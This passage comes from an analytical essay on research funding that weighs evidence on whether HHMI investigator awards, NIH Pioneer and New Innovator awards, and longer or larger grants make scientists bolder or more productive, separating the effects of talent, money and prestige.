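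The economists are also cautious about scaling up the HHMI program. HHMI appointed about 24 of these investigators a year from scientists nominated by universities, while NIH supports tens of thousands. Because the weighting makes the controls resemble appointees, the 97% estimate applies to scientists who were already at that level. It doesn't show what would happen if an ordinary R01 holder got the same terms. HHMI's reviews would also be hard to extend because they take up eminent scientists' time. When the draft came out, NIH was already trying longer awards for unusual ideas on a very small scale, with seven Pioneer Awards and 33 New Innovator Awards planned for 2010, all for five years.

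NIH also faces political constraints that a private institute does not. HHMI pays its investigators from its own endowment, whereas Congress sets NIH's budget every year, and members can ask what the money has produced. NIH would therefore find it difficult to promise scientists funding through five years of failure.

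## What produced the difference: terms, talent, money or prestige

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that HHMI's terms probably produced the gap between its investigators and the controls, though they concede that this takes "an interpretive leap". The award also brought each laboratory money, prestige and a stronger pool of applicants, and the jury may have chosen scientists who would have done as well without it. If the jury's choice of scientists produced the gap, giving longer and more forgiving grants to other scientists would achieve little. If the money produced it, a funder could get the same results by enlarging ordinary grants.

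### Talent

At appointment, the investigators had published an average of 8.5 top 1% papers and the controls 3.7, a ratio of 2.3. A few extraordinary records (one investigator had 73) widen the gap between the averages, and the medians were closer, at 5 and 3. From then until 2006, the average investigator published about another 12.5 top 1% papers and the average control about another 4.2, a ratio of 3.0. So in relative terms, most of the investigators' later lead existed before HHMI funded them.

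Ricón argues on Nintil that the investigators were so much better than the controls that statistics can't easily correct for the difference. The control group was more than five times as large, so it should have included some of the very best scientists, yet its most successful member finished with 38 top 1% papers and the most successful investigator with 144. This point is weaker than it looks, because the economists dropped the four investigators whose records no control could match, probably including the most extreme. Ricón's stronger objection is about what a publication record leaves out.

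The economists estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from papers published as head of a laboratory, NIH money, sex, degree, type of laboratory and a few other factors. In the fullest version of their model, each extra top 1% paper added about three percentage points to the chance of appointment. Women were about 12 percentage points more likely to be appointed than men with similar records. NIH money made no detectable difference, although HHMI's administrators had said that juries valued it.

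The model's pseudo-R², a measure of how well it accounts for who won, is 0.16. On the usual definition this is 1 − ln L / ln L₀, where L is the probability of the actual set of appointments under the model and L₀ is its probability if every scientist had an equal chance. HHMI appointed 73 of the 466 scientists. With equal chances, the (geometric) average probability given to each scientist's actual outcome is about 65%. The model raises it to about 69%, so knowing the records helps only a little in guessing whom HHMI appointed.

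If the jury chose almost at random among equally good people, the model would predict the winners poorly, but the comparison would be fairer. The comparison is less fair if the jury saw something that predicts future work and that the model missed. Ricón thinks it probably did, because HHMI interviews candidates late in the process. He says that anyone trying to guess the winners would at least want to read some of the candidates' papers or visit their laboratories. He also points to earlier work in which a statistical model predicted a proposal's future citations less accurately the higher reviewers ranked it, so outstanding proposals were harder to identify from data than weak ones.

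He compares the problem to picking fund managers. An investor lists the 100 funds with the best returns over the past five years. Some have good managers and others have been lucky, but their past returns look the same. Over the next five years, the lucky ones fall back towards the average. Anyone who could tell the two apart at the start and chose the well-managed funds would seem to have improved them.

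An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 scientists have identical records. Over the next decade, 40 of them will publish three top 1% papers each, and the other 60, who have been lucky so far, will publish one each. HHMI appoints 20 of the 100, and the award has no effect on their output.

| How well the jury spots the 40 | How many of the 40 it appoints | Papers per appointee | Papers per scientist passed over | Apparent effect of the award |
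|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0% |
| Fairly well | 14 | 2.40 | 1.65 | 45% |
| Perfectly | 20 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 100% |

Neither weighting nor comparing scientists with their own past can remove this effect, because all the records are the same. But with these numbers, only a perfect jury would produce a gain near the 97% the economists estimated. Reviewers of the same application often disagree, so a jury that good is unlikely, but a fairly good one could still account for a large part of the gain.

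The economists reply that the juries for the early-career prizes, which the controls had won, had much the same members as HHMI's and so were probably as good at recognising bold scientists. By their own description, though, those juries choose scientists who have just set up a laboratory, when it is hard to tell their work from their former supervisor's. Most HHMI appointees were close to tenure, by which time even the same jurors would know much more about them.

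The papers themselves contain better evidence. The weighted controls and the investigators published at similar rates in the six years before appointment and for about three years afterwards. Ricón's analogy predicts the matched records before the award, but it also implies that lucky scientists should start to fall behind soon after it, so the three-year delay is hard to explain that way. The economists also asked eight current and former investigators whether they had needed time to retool. Some had waited until their first renewal to try anything new, while others had wanted to start at once on a different disease or laboratory animal.

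The rise in flops is also evidence against talent as the only explanation, but a flop can be a mild failure. The least cited paper that Iva Greenwald of Columbia University published before her 1994 appointment was at the 52nd percentile for its year, and her three later flops were at the 32nd, 44th and 50th. When the economists instead used a fixed standard, counting papers in the bottom quarter for citations, they still estimated more failures among investigators, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on. The 35% figure for flops also compares the two groups only after the award, so a lasting difference in boldness between them could have produced it.

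The economists accept that they can't rule out that the jury was skilled at picking scientists already inclined to take risks. That wouldn't make the terms irrelevant, because a bold scientist funded by an R01 may still do the safe work that reviewers want. The terms would make no difference only if these scientists would have ignored their reviewers anyway, as Mario Capecchi did.

### Money

Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI investigators published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. After appointment, investigators received an average of about $2.8 million each from NIH in addition to HHMI's support, while the controls received about $4.1 million from NIH. The investigators received less from NIH partly because they submitted fewer R01 applications (3.2 each between 2003 and 2008, against 5.1 for the controls).

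The HHMI award may well have produced no more top papers per dollar than R01s did. If it nearly doubled an investigator's top 1% papers, the cost per top paper would equal the controls' once the investigator's total funding was also nearly double theirs, at about $8.1 million. HHMI would have had to supply $5.3 million of this, or about $440,000 a year over 12 years. Its support was about $1 million a year in the early 2020s, though it was probably lower in the 1990s. This rough calculation leaves out money from other funders.

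Equal output per dollar would show that money caused the gain only if the controls could have doubled their output with twice the money. The economists doubt this because good ideas may be scarce. A scientist with two good ideas and money for both will spend any further money on weaker ones, so output per dollar falls as funding rises. In that case, investigators who matched the controls' output per dollar on twice the money did better than the controls would have done with the same funding.

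Economists measure the effect of money on output with an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when funding rises by 1%. If funding doubles and the elasticity is e, output is multiplied by 2^e. Money alone could therefore produce a 97% gain only if e were about 1, meaning output grows in proportion to funding. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be 23%. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren estimated in 2007 that R01 funding had a small effect on a scientist's citations, often too small to distinguish from zero. Azoulay and colleagues mention this result but warn against applying it to the scientists they studied, since it comes from comparing applicants on either side of NIH's funding line. Scientists of HHMI's standard may have more good ideas than they can pay for, so extra money might help them more.

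The award's cost per paper is a separate question from what caused its effect. Even if the terms produced the whole gain, a funder with a fixed budget would want to know how many R01s the same money could have funded.

According to Nintil, HHMI also requires investigators to spend 75% of their working time on research, a rule that R01s don't have. Investigators may therefore spend more hours on research than controls with the same budget, which would raise their output even if their willingness to take risks didn't change.

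Money less obviously explains the investigators' newer and more varied subjects, because the keyword measures compare the mix of topics, not the number of papers. But the change was small. Ricón puts the fall in the average age of keywords at about 0.027 years and calls it negligible. He seems to have misread the table, which gives the estimate as a proportion, so the fall is closer to 2.7% of about 23 years, or seven months. He is right, though, that the plain before-and-after estimate isn't clearly different from zero.

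### Prestige

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that well-known scientists get more credit than lesser-known scientists for work of the same quality. He called this the Matthew effect. If HHMI's name brought its investigators extra citations, some of their papers would have reached the top 1% without being any better.

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, tested how status affects citations, using papers that 424 investigators had published before HHMI appointed them. They matched 3,636 of these papers, about half the total, with papers by early-career prize winners. The papers in each pair appeared in the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors, and had almost the same number of citations up to the appointment. Any later gap in citations should therefore come from the investigator's new status.

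After the award, citations to the investigators' papers rose 12% above the expected level, according to MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*. In the 2012 version of the study, nearly all the gain went to papers from the year before appointment, while older papers gained little or nothing. The recent papers collected 24 extra citations over ten years, 35% more than their controls' average of 68. This gain was about twice as large in lower-profile journals, and larger for papers on new subjects and for younger investigators. Azoulay told MIT News that the award adds little to a paper in *Cell*, *Nature* or *Science*.

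A 12% gain in citations can raise the number of top 1% papers by more than 12%, because many papers are just below the cut-off. Suppose the number of papers with more than x citations falls in proportion to 1/x^a near the cut-off. If each of an investigator's papers gains a fraction g in citations, the number above the cut-off is multiplied by (1 + g)^a. Values of 2 and 3 for a are plausible for highly cited papers.

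| Gain in citations | More papers above the cut-off if a = 2 | More papers above the cut-off if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 25% | 40% |
| 35% | 82% | 146% |

Prestige can raise a paper's citations, but it can't directly produce more papers. The figure to compare with the table is therefore the award's 42% increase in the chance that any one paper would reach the top 1%. A 12% gain in citations would account for more than half of that increase, and possibly nearly all of it. Given these numbers, the HHMI study's claim that a status explanation "appears unwarranted" is too strong.

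Other evidence suggests that prestige did less than the table allows. The gain was smallest in high-profile journals, where most top 1% papers probably appear. Investigators can put the HHMI name on their papers from the first day, so extra citations from prestige should have opened a gap between the groups within a year or two, yet the gap took four or five years to appear. Prestige should also have reduced the investigators' share of flops by lifting their weakest papers, but that share hardly changed. However, some early gain from prestige could have gone unnoticed if investigators published less while they started new work.

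Azoulay, Stuart and Wang also note that their test covers only readers' opinion of existing work. Status may also help scientists get into prominent journals or obtain better equipment, so its full benefit could be considerably larger than the gain in citations.

### Trainees and nominations

Status or freedom may also have drawn better people to HHMI laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues think it likely that students and postdoctoral researchers who liked to explore chose these laboratories, which would help explain why so many of them later won early-career prizes. If the freedom attracted them, this gain would partly result from the terms. But it would shrink if funders offered the same terms widely, because a laboratory that attracts the best applicants takes them from others.

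The study may understate the award's effect, because working with an investigator may have improved the controls' papers. Of the 73 investigators, 59 had written papers with at least one of the controls, and ten had done so with five or more.

Scientists who like risk couldn't seek out the award by applying, because at the time universities nominated the candidates. Each university had few places to fill, about two on average for both groups. Ricón replies that a university that knows what HHMI looks for will nominate bold scientists anyway. He adds that candidates now apply directly, so this kind of sorting would be harder to rule out if the study were repeated with recent appointees.

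### Whether the result would hold today

Many R01 grants now last five years, the usual first HHMI term for the scientists in the study. If the longer term caused most of the difference, a new comparison with scientists on five-year R01s should find a smaller gap. If the lenient first review and the two years of funding after a refused renewal caused most of it, the gap should remain, since R01s still offer neither.

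Other researchers seem to have been slow to check the result. Ricón looked through more than 400 citations of the study around the end of 2020 and found no attempt to challenge it, which he called "somewhat worrying" for a claim of this size.

Among these studies, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang come closest to providing a second estimate, also by comparing papers written after appointment. Their larger set of investigators, appointed between 1984 and 2003, received about ten more citations per paper than controls of the same sex and career age with the same number of earlier hits. By coincidence, this gain is also 12%, and under the assumptions in the table above it would put 25% to 40% more of their papers in the top 1%. That is close to the HHMI study's 42%, so the gain per paper seems fairly robust. But the two studies share a lead author and overlapping groups of scientists, and this comparison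 of new papers, like the earlier one, may reflect differences in talent. When Azoulay, Stuart and Wang also matched the papers by journal, more than a third of the yearly gain disappeared.

### Designs that could separate the explanations

Comparing winners with runners-up would narrow the difference in talent, since the jury took both groups seriously. Azoulay and colleagues could not do this for HHMI because they had no information on its runners-up. Evaluators of NIH's Pioneer Award did compare winners with other finalists, but the jury may have picked the stronger candidates.

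Where reviewers score each application numerically and fund everything above a line, researchers can compare applicants just above it with those just below, who should be almost equally good. The economists couldn't use this method for HHMI because its reviewers gave letter grades and the standard for appointment moved with the quality of the year's nominees. The method also measures the combined effect of winning and everything that follows from it. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a competition in which applicants just above the line went on to collect more than twice as much funding as those just below. Winners had more resources for further applications and losers stopped competing, so later differences in their work would partly reflect the extra money.

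Choosing winners by lot from a list of finalists would remove talent as an explanation, but winners would still get the terms, the money and the prestige together. To isolate the effect of the terms, a funder could give every winner the same title and yearly budget, then assign half of them by lot to a strict review after three years and half to a lenient one after five. To test the effect of money, it could vary the budget and keep the terms identical. Prestige would have much less influence on how experts rated the resulting papers if they couldn't see the authors' names.

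Such a trial would have to be fairly large, because scientists differ widely in how many top papers they publish. In the HHMI study, the standard deviation was about as large as the average in both groups. With that much variation, a trial would need about 35 scientists in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 97% gain, and about 120 for a 44% gain. At HHMI's rate of about 24 appointments a year, the larger trial would take ten years to fill, and the papers would take most of another decade to appear and collect citations.

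## Tests on other awards to people

NIH began choosing winners of its own award to people, the Director's Pioneer Award, in 2004. It didn't choose them at random, and they already had better records than most scientists, so the award's evaluators faced the same problem as the economists who studied HHMI. The evaluators compared the winners with five other groups, each similar to the winners in a different way. Some groups had similar records but smaller grants, some had nearly won, and some had cost NIH the same in total.

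### What a Pioneer receives

In the briefing *Evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award Program-DP1*, Anderson (2013), then a senior NIH official, traces the award to worries that NIH's usual review was too conservative to support risky, visionary research. NIH hoped that judging the person would reward past creativity and encourage scientists to go in new directions. In its early years the award paid $500,000 a year for five years in direct costs (research costs, excluding university overheads). Applicants submitted a five-page essay and three letters of reference, but no budget, and they needed no preliminary data. Winners had to spend at least 51% of their research effort on the project.

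The Pioneer Award's terms differ from HHMI's in two ways. NIH required the work to be an entirely new direction for the scientist, while HHMI investigators may continue their existing work. The Pioneer Award also can't be renewed. NIH told applicants in 2004 that it was meant to "jump-start or redirect" a research programme and that winners should seek later funding from the usual sources. In Gustavo Manso's model, scientists explore because the same funder will still be there to reward a later success, but Pioneers return to ordinary review panels after five years. The award is therefore a test of generous funding and wide latitude over a fixed term, without HHMI's lenient renewal.

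Each year NIH interviewed 22 to 25 finalists, and a panel of outside experts sorted them into three tiers. NIH's leaders made the final choice. They also considered how much funding a candidate already had and whether an R01 could pay for the work, so they sometimes passed over strong scientists whose ideas seemed fundable elsewhere.

### The five comparison groups

In *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer Award (NDPA) Program* (2012), Lal, Wilson and colleagues studied all 35 scientists who won the award between 2004 and 2006. They counted papers through the end of 2011, five to seven years after the awards began. The HHMI investigators took four to five years to pull ahead of their controls, so a similar effect among Pioneers would only just have begun to show.

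The evaluators first tried to find R01s of the same size. Only 2% of the 12,007 new R01s from those years paid $2.5 million or more in direct costs. Of the 183 closest in size, about 85% supported clinical research, whereas Pioneers mostly did basic research. So the evaluators matched grants by topic and scientist instead of size. Software that groups grants by their wording found 730 R01s on topics like the Pioneers'. The evaluators chose the 35 whose holders most resembled the Pioneers in career age, institution, degree, early prizes and previous NIH funding. According to Anderson, these grants cost about half as much in total as the Pioneer awards.

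The other groups were:

- the 35 holders of those matched R01s, for comparisons that cover everything a scientist published and not only the papers from one grant;
- 30 finalists who did not win;
- 39 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 2005;
- 30 random collections of new R01s, each costing about the same as the 35 Pioneer awards (roughly $87.5 million) and typically containing 86 grants.

The finalists were a strong group. One of them, in 2004, was Oliver Smithies, who later shared Mario Capecchi's Nobel Prize.

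The evaluators found no clear difference between the pre-award records of the Pioneers and those of the matched R01 holders, finalists or HHMI investigators in papers, total citations or h-index (the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each). But with 30 to 39 people in each group, a test can miss a fairly large difference. Ricón notes on Nintil that the finalists had slightly fewer citations and a slightly lower h-index than the winners.

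The evaluators also asked 94 experts to rate each scientist's five best papers. The experts completed 336 ratings of whole sets and 1,587 ratings of single papers, or 1,923 in all, covering 510 papers. (Ricón gives 1,923 as the number of papers.)

### Pioneers against similar scientists

The Pioneer awards yielded 518 papers by the end of 2011, and the matched R01s yielded 295. But the Pioneers had about twice the money, and Lal and colleagues found no detectable difference in papers or citations per dollar between the two kinds of grant. Half of the Pioneer papers appeared in the top 1% of journals, compared with just under a third of the papers from matched R01s. Several Pioneer papers had more than 400 citations, while no paper from a matched R01 had more than 281.

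The experts rated Pioneers clearly higher for both impact and innovation. Ricón reads the charts as showing that the upper quarter of the matched R01s scored about the same as the lower quarter of the Pioneers. But the method favoured the larger awards, because Pioneers averaged about 15 papers each from the award and matched R01 holders about eight. Even if the papers were equally good on average, a perfect selection of each scientist's best five would average the 81st percentile for Pioneers and the 67th for R01 holders.

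Two further features of the ratings favoured the Pioneers. Most Pioneers (26 of the 35) chose their own best papers, but NIH staff chose them for only 12 of the R01s, and a formula based on citations and journals picked the rest. The evaluators hid which award had paid for each paper but left the authors' names and the journal titles visible. Papers in more prestigious journals got higher ratings, perhaps because those journals had selected better papers or because their titles impressed the experts.

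Among the matched R01s, larger grants did not receive noticeably higher ratings than smaller ones. This suggests that money is not the whole explanation, but the evidence is weak because there were only 35 grants.

The evaluators found stronger evidence for the award when they looked at everything the scientists published afterwards. Pioneers, matched R01 holders and finalists published similar numbers of papers, but the Pioneers' papers were more often very highly cited.

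| Group | Papers with at least 86 citations | Papers in the top 0.5% of journals |
|---|---|---|
| HHMI investigators | 12% | 41% |
| Pioneers | 10% | 25% |
| Matched R01 holders | 3% | 12% |
| Finalists | 3% | 11% |

The threefold gap in highly cited papers is hard to explain by output, because the groups published at similar rates. The evaluators calculated that chance would almost never produce the difference in citations per paper. Their test overstates how certain this is, because it treats the papers as independent when they all came from a few dozen laboratories. Two or three exceptional laboratories among the Pioneers could account for much of the gap.

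When the evaluators instead counted total citations per scientist, they found no clear difference between Pioneers and either the matched R01 holders or the finalists. They wrote in their closing summary that Pioneers had more citations, but their own test doesn't support this. The award could still have had an effect. If citations vary between scientists as much as the number of top 1% papers did in the HHMI study, groups of 35 are too small to detect an increase much smaller than a doubling.

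A second gap is that the evaluators did not compare the journals in which the scientists had published before the award, or how often they had produced a very highly cited paper. They did check that the groups had similar totals of papers and citations at the time of the award. If Pioneers were already ahead on journals or highly cited papers, the differences in the table above partly reflect whom NIH chose rather than the effect of the award.

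### What the same money buys in ordinary grants

Anderson asked the programme a harder question, whether $1 million would buy more innovation and impact as Pioneer awards or as R01s. The random collections of R01s address this because each collection cost as much as the 35 Pioneer awards. The table uses counts by Lal and colleagues. The last three rows are calculated from their figures, assuming that the matched R01s cost exactly half as much as the Pioneer awards.

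| | Pioneer awards | Matched R01s | Typical random collection of R01s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 35 | 35 | 86 |
| Direct costs | $87.5 million | About half that | About $87.5 million |
| Papers | 266 | 266 | 530 |
| Total citations | 5,031 | 4,293 | 5,757 |
| Citations needed to be in the grants' own top 10% of papers | 55 | 52 | 32 |
| Citations per $1 million | 57 | 98 | 66 |
| Papers with more than 55 citations | About 21 | About 15 | About 12 |
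| The same, per $87.5 million | About 21 | About 30 | About 12 |

The evaluators say that the Pioneers scored "as well as or higher than" the random R01s on measures of impact. That fits citations per paper but is generous for total citations. The Pioneers' total was within the range of the random collections, but the median collection's total was 14% higher. Ricón says on Nintil that the Pioneers had fewer total citations than most random collections, which is correct, and fewer than the matched R01s, which is not. The matched R01s had fewer total citations than the Pioneers, though more for each dollar.

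Ricón also noted that nobody had worked out the number of very highly cited papers per dollar. The table's estimate suggests that $87.5 million spent on Pioneers bought almost twice as many papers with more than 55 citations as the same money spread over random R01s. A funder would therefore prefer the Pioneers if it cares mainly about breakthroughs, but the random R01s if it cares about total output, though only slightly if it measures output in citations. The estimates are rough because they are based on shares (10%, 7% and 3%) that the evaluators had rounded.

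On these figures, the matched R01 holders produced the most highly cited papers per dollar, about 30 for each $87.5 million. They were accomplished scientists at leading universities, working on ordinary project grants. Their papers were also cited more than those in each of the 30 random collections, both at the median and in the most cited tenth. Lal and colleagues conclude that this advantage probably came from the scientists or their fields, since the type of grant was the same. By the same reasoning, much of the Pioneers' advantage over the random R01s probably came from NIH's choice of people. The award's terms could explain only the smaller differences between Pioneers and the matched R01 holders. For example, 10% of the Pioneers' papers had more than 55 citations, compared with 7% of the matched R01 holders' papers.

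However, the counts behind the table are incomplete and understate the Pioneers' results. For the comparison with random R01s, the evaluators used an NIH database that stopped at the end of 2010, and they did not clean its records further. A more careful search through 2011 found 518 Pioneer papers and 295 from the matched R01s, and the database held 266 of each. Some of the gap arises because Pioneers tended to publish later in their awards. If the missing papers averaged about four citations each, the Pioneers' total would match that of the random collections, even if a tenth of the R01 papers were missing too. The matched R01s' lead per dollar is also doubtful, since it disappears in the fuller count.

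So the Pioneer Award had no clear advantage or disadvantage in citations per dollar, and it probably produced more highly cited papers than the same money would have if spread over typical R01s. The comparison with matched R01s gives little reason to think that the same scientists would have produced less per dollar on ordinary grants. Anderson, however, told NIH that higher funding appeared to lead to higher impact and that the evaluation's results compelled it to continue the programme.

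### Pioneers against Howard Hughes investigators

If HHMI's award works because it is renewable, its investigators should have outperformed Pioneers, who knew their money would end after five years. HHMI investigators did publish more, with a median of 37 papers after the award compared with 21.5, and they had more citations in total. But Lal and colleagues estimated HHMI's support at about $960,000 a year for each scientist, including salary and equipment, and the Pioneer Award's at about $600,000, including salary. HHMI investigators thus had 1.6 times the money and published about 1.7 times as many papers. When the evaluators added each scientist's other NIH grants, the two groups had similar numbers of papers and citations per dollar.

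The experts saw no clear difference in innovation between the two groups. They rated HHMI investigators' individual papers as having more impact, but not their sets of five papers.

The evaluators suggest that the differences came from the money, the people or their fields, not from flexibility or risk-taking, because both awards encourage those. The comparison rules out a large advantage per dollar for HHMI's longer commitment, at least over six years, but it does not show that renewal makes no difference. The HHMI investigators were younger and only six years into support that usually lasts much longer, so slow projects had not had time to succeed. The funding figures are also averages applied to everyone and do not account for grants from other agencies, and some Pioneers also held HHMI awards.

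### Did the freedom change the research?

In an earlier evaluation of the 2004 and 2005 awards, 7 of 21 Pioneers said they had moved to something different from what they had planned, and 6 of 21 judged that their project had failed, according to Nintil. Ricón argues that some failures are a good sign, because a programme for risky research with none would not be taking enough risk. The award already required a new direction, so the seven who changed plans were changing direction a second time, which would have been harder with an R01.

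The failure rate is hard to interpret because nobody asked the holders of ordinary grants the same question. A scientist may also call a project a failure because it missed an ambitious goal, even if it produced useful papers.

The evaluators also asked unsuccessful applicants what had happened to their ideas. About 80% had pursued them at least in part, using other grants or working without funding, and 24% had pursued them in full. NIH had set up the award to pay for research that would not otherwise happen, so these answers suggest that much of the work would have gone ahead in some form anyway. But the unsuccessful applicants are a poor guide to what the winners would have done, because reviewers turned some of them down for having ideas that looked likely to win ordinary funding. Ricón quotes one comment that a candidate already had an R01 application pending on the subject. The winners'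 ideas were probably harder to fund elsewhere. The figures also don't show how much smaller or slower the projects were without the award.

Measures taken from the papers give mixed support for bolder work. The experts rated the Pioneers' approaches as more innovative than those of the matched R01 holders, but their ratings of innovation and impact were so closely correlated that both may reflect one overall judgement. Lal and colleagues used text-mining software to measure how far each paper's subject was from the rest of NIH-funded research, and the Pioneers' papers were no further away than anyone else's. The Pioneers drew on about as many disciplines as the matched R01 holders and fewer than the finalists who lost, although those finalists had no measurable lead before the award.

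The Pioneers' papers came out later in the grant than those from the matched R01s, and other scientists cited them faster once they appeared. Work in a new direction might well follow that pattern, since such work takes time to start. But larger projects and more selective journals can also delay publication, so the timing is only weak evidence of exploration.

### The New Innovator Award

Pioneers can be at any stage of their careers. NIH's New Innovator Award applies the same idea to scientists within ten years of their final research degree or medical residency who have not yet won a substantial NIH grant. *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health Director's New Innovator Award Program* (Mary Tinkle and colleagues, 2016) compared the winners from 2007 to 2009 with 115 scientists who had won their first R01 in the same years, matched on sex, field, earlier papers, type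 of degree and type of institution.

The comparison is useful because both groups had just received five years of NIH money at the start of their independent careers. It doesn't test whether unsuccessful applicants would have done as well, since every scientist in the comparison group had won a grant.

The evaluators asked senior scientists who had all held an R01 for at least ten consecutive years and served on NIH panels to judge the work. These reviewers belonged to the system whose caution the award was meant to get around, but they still rated New Innovator research as more innovative and riskier than the R01 research. The winners rated their own research the same way, though that could be expected of scientists who had won an award for bold ideas.

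Papers from the New Innovator awards had higher citation rates and appeared in more prominent journals than papers from the R01s. But the New Innovator awards produced fewer papers, and those papers took longer to appear. Tinkle and colleagues think this may be because new findings need more data and more rounds of review.

But when the evaluators looked at everything the scientists published after the award, the two groups had written similar numbers of papers, with similar citation rates. The winners published in more prominent journals after the award, but they had done so before it too. The award may have changed which papers were credited to it more than it changed the work. For example, winners may have credited it with their boldest papers and used other grants for the rest. Whatever the reason, a funder that counted only papers credited to its own grants would have seen an effect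 that wasn't there in the scientists' whole output.

In the New Innovator study, a gap in journals that looked like an effect of the award already existed when the scientists applied. The Pioneer evaluators reported a similar gap but didn't check whether it had existed earlier.

The two groups were similar on most measures of career progress, including how often they expanded their laboratories and changed institutions. New Innovators applied for and won more new NIH grants, while R01 holders won more renewals, as expected, because their grants could be renewed. The two groups had similar success rates per application when new grants and renewals were combined. More than a third of the New Innovators won no new R01 after the award. Some winners also said in interviews that their universities did not count the award as equivalent to an R01 in tenure decisions, so young scientists may still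 feel pressure to win ordinary grants despite having five years of freedom.

The R01 holders may have had more freedom than their grants suggest. Both groups told the evaluators that they had changed their research plans during the five years, which is consistent with the common practice of treating an R01's project description loosely. New Innovators were still more likely to say that their award gave them the time and flexibility for unconventional work. But the gap in freedom between the two awards is smaller than the rules imply, and so is the effect one could expect from it.

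Tinkle and colleagues caution that their evaluation does not show that the award caused any of the differences. They also collected their data only one to three years after the awards ended, which may be too early to judge risky research.

### Results side by side

These evaluations cover a small part of the money that funders give to people. Ricón surveyed the evidence around the end of 2020 and found little on the effectiveness of the Investigator Awards from the Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity. He found no analysis of whether Canada's seven-year Foundation Grants had produced better science.

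| Study | Comparison group | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lal and colleagues, 35 Pioneers | 35 matched R01s and their holders | More highly cited papers and better expert ratings, but no detectable difference in papers or citations per dollar | The R01s cost about half as much, and experts could see authors and journals |
| Lal and colleagues, 35 Pioneers | 30 finalists who did not win | Similar numbers of papers, but 10% of Pioneers' papers had at least 86 citations, against 3% | The winners may already have been stronger, and the finalists' later funding is unknown |
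| Lal and colleagues, 35 Pioneers | 39 HHMI investigators | Fewer papers and citations, but about the same per dollar | Funding figures are estimates, and six years is short for HHMI's long support |
| Lal and colleagues, 35 Pioneers | 30 random collections of R01s of equal cost | Half the papers and slightly fewer citations, but more highly cited papers | The database missed almost half of the Pioneers' papers, and the scientists and fields differed |
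| Earlier Pioneer evaluation, reported by Nintil | Unsuccessful applicants | 7 of 21 Pioneers changed direction and 6 judged their project a failure; 80% of unsuccessful applicants pursued the idea at least in part | Scientists judged their own work, and reviewers had rejected some ideas for being fundable elsewhere |
| Tinkle and colleagues, New Innovators | 115 matched scientists with a first R01 | Work rated bolder and award papers cited more, but no difference in citations across all later papers | The awards had ended only one to three years earlier |

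## Length, size and freedom taken separately

The Pioneer and New Innovator awards, like the HHMI award, changed several terms at once, so their evaluators could not tell how much each one mattered. Real grants offer few chances to separate length from size. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) examined 222,041 grants that US funders made to large American universities from 2000 to 2012. Fewer than 1.5% ran for more than six years and paid less than $1 million, so they asked professors about hypothetical grants.

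### Length

The economists Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 of the American universities that spend most on research. 3.3% completed the survey, which left 4,175 active researchers in all fields, including the humanities. Each imagined suddenly receiving a grant for any research they liked. Myers and Tham randomly varied the amount from $100,000 to $2 million and the length from two to ten years. Each professor then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

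The last two columns of the table convert the economists' estimates into the effect of doubling the grant's length or amount, in percentage points.

| Change | Professors choosing it | Doubling the length | Doubling the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Increase speed | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
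| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Only three of the ten effects remain clear after a correction for testing all ten at once. Longer grants and larger grants both made speed less of a priority, and larger grants led researchers to favour bigger versions of existing projects. Myers and Tham suggest that small grants promote exploration, but chance could explain the shift in new directions.

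Doubling a grant's length raised the share of professors choosing riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among those with tenure than among those without. Given the average effect, and that 59% of the sample had tenure, this implies a rise of roughly four points for tenured professors and no rise, or a small fall, for the rest. Myers told Nature (2024) that a professor who has to win renewal every year or two cares more about results in that time than about whether a grant lasts five years or ten. Franzoni and Veugelers also review research finding that scholars move further from their earlier work after getting tenure.

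HHMI's investigators mostly had tenure or were close to it, so they belong to the group that responds to length. HHMI said that extending its term from five years to seven would give scientists the stability to take more risk. But the survey suggests a gain of only about two points among tenured professors, which is small for a funder hoping to produce many more breakthroughs.

Professors lost nothing by giving bold answers, and Myers and Tham list their reliance on stated intentions as a key limitation. They also forced a choice of two options, so the answers show professors' priorities but not how much more risk they would take. The imaginary donor also didn't promise later support, unlike the funder in Manso's model.

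Franzoni and Veugelers describe two studies of what scientists and reviewers did. In one, R01 grants whose early results reflected greater risk-taking had renewal rates 4% to 9.5% lower. A longer grant postpones the renewal review, but a scientist who expects one still has a reason to avoid risk. The other study followed applicants to the European Research Council (ERC), which funds researchers across Europe. Winning a grant did not detectably make senior scientists' work more novel. Early-career winners did more novel work than rejected early-career applicants, but partly because the rejected applicants moved to safer topics.

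Longer terms also mean fewer renewals and so fewer gaps in funding, a benefit that does not depend on risk. According to the Good Science Project, when a laboratory's only R01 lapses for 30 days or more before renewal, its graduate students and postdocs are more likely to have no recorded job later.

José Luis Ricón argues in Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* that a series of shorter grants with milestones could deliver most of the benefits of a long one. He could not think of a long project that nobody could have assessed along the way, and notes that the Apollo programme was demonstrating rockets within two years. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, also emphasize that staged grants are good at promoting productive use of the money. But Apollo's managers could see whether a rocket flew, while slow work like gene targeting offers no such early test.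 If reviewers mark down risky work at renewal, as the R01 study suggests, more frequent reviews would give them more chances to do so.

### How much money scientists would give up for time

Myers and Tham next offered each professor two grants. They gave the amount and length of the shorter one but only the length of the longer one, and asked what amount would make the two equally attractive. They assumed that a grant of amount A lasting D years has a value proportional to

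A^γ × D^(1−γ),

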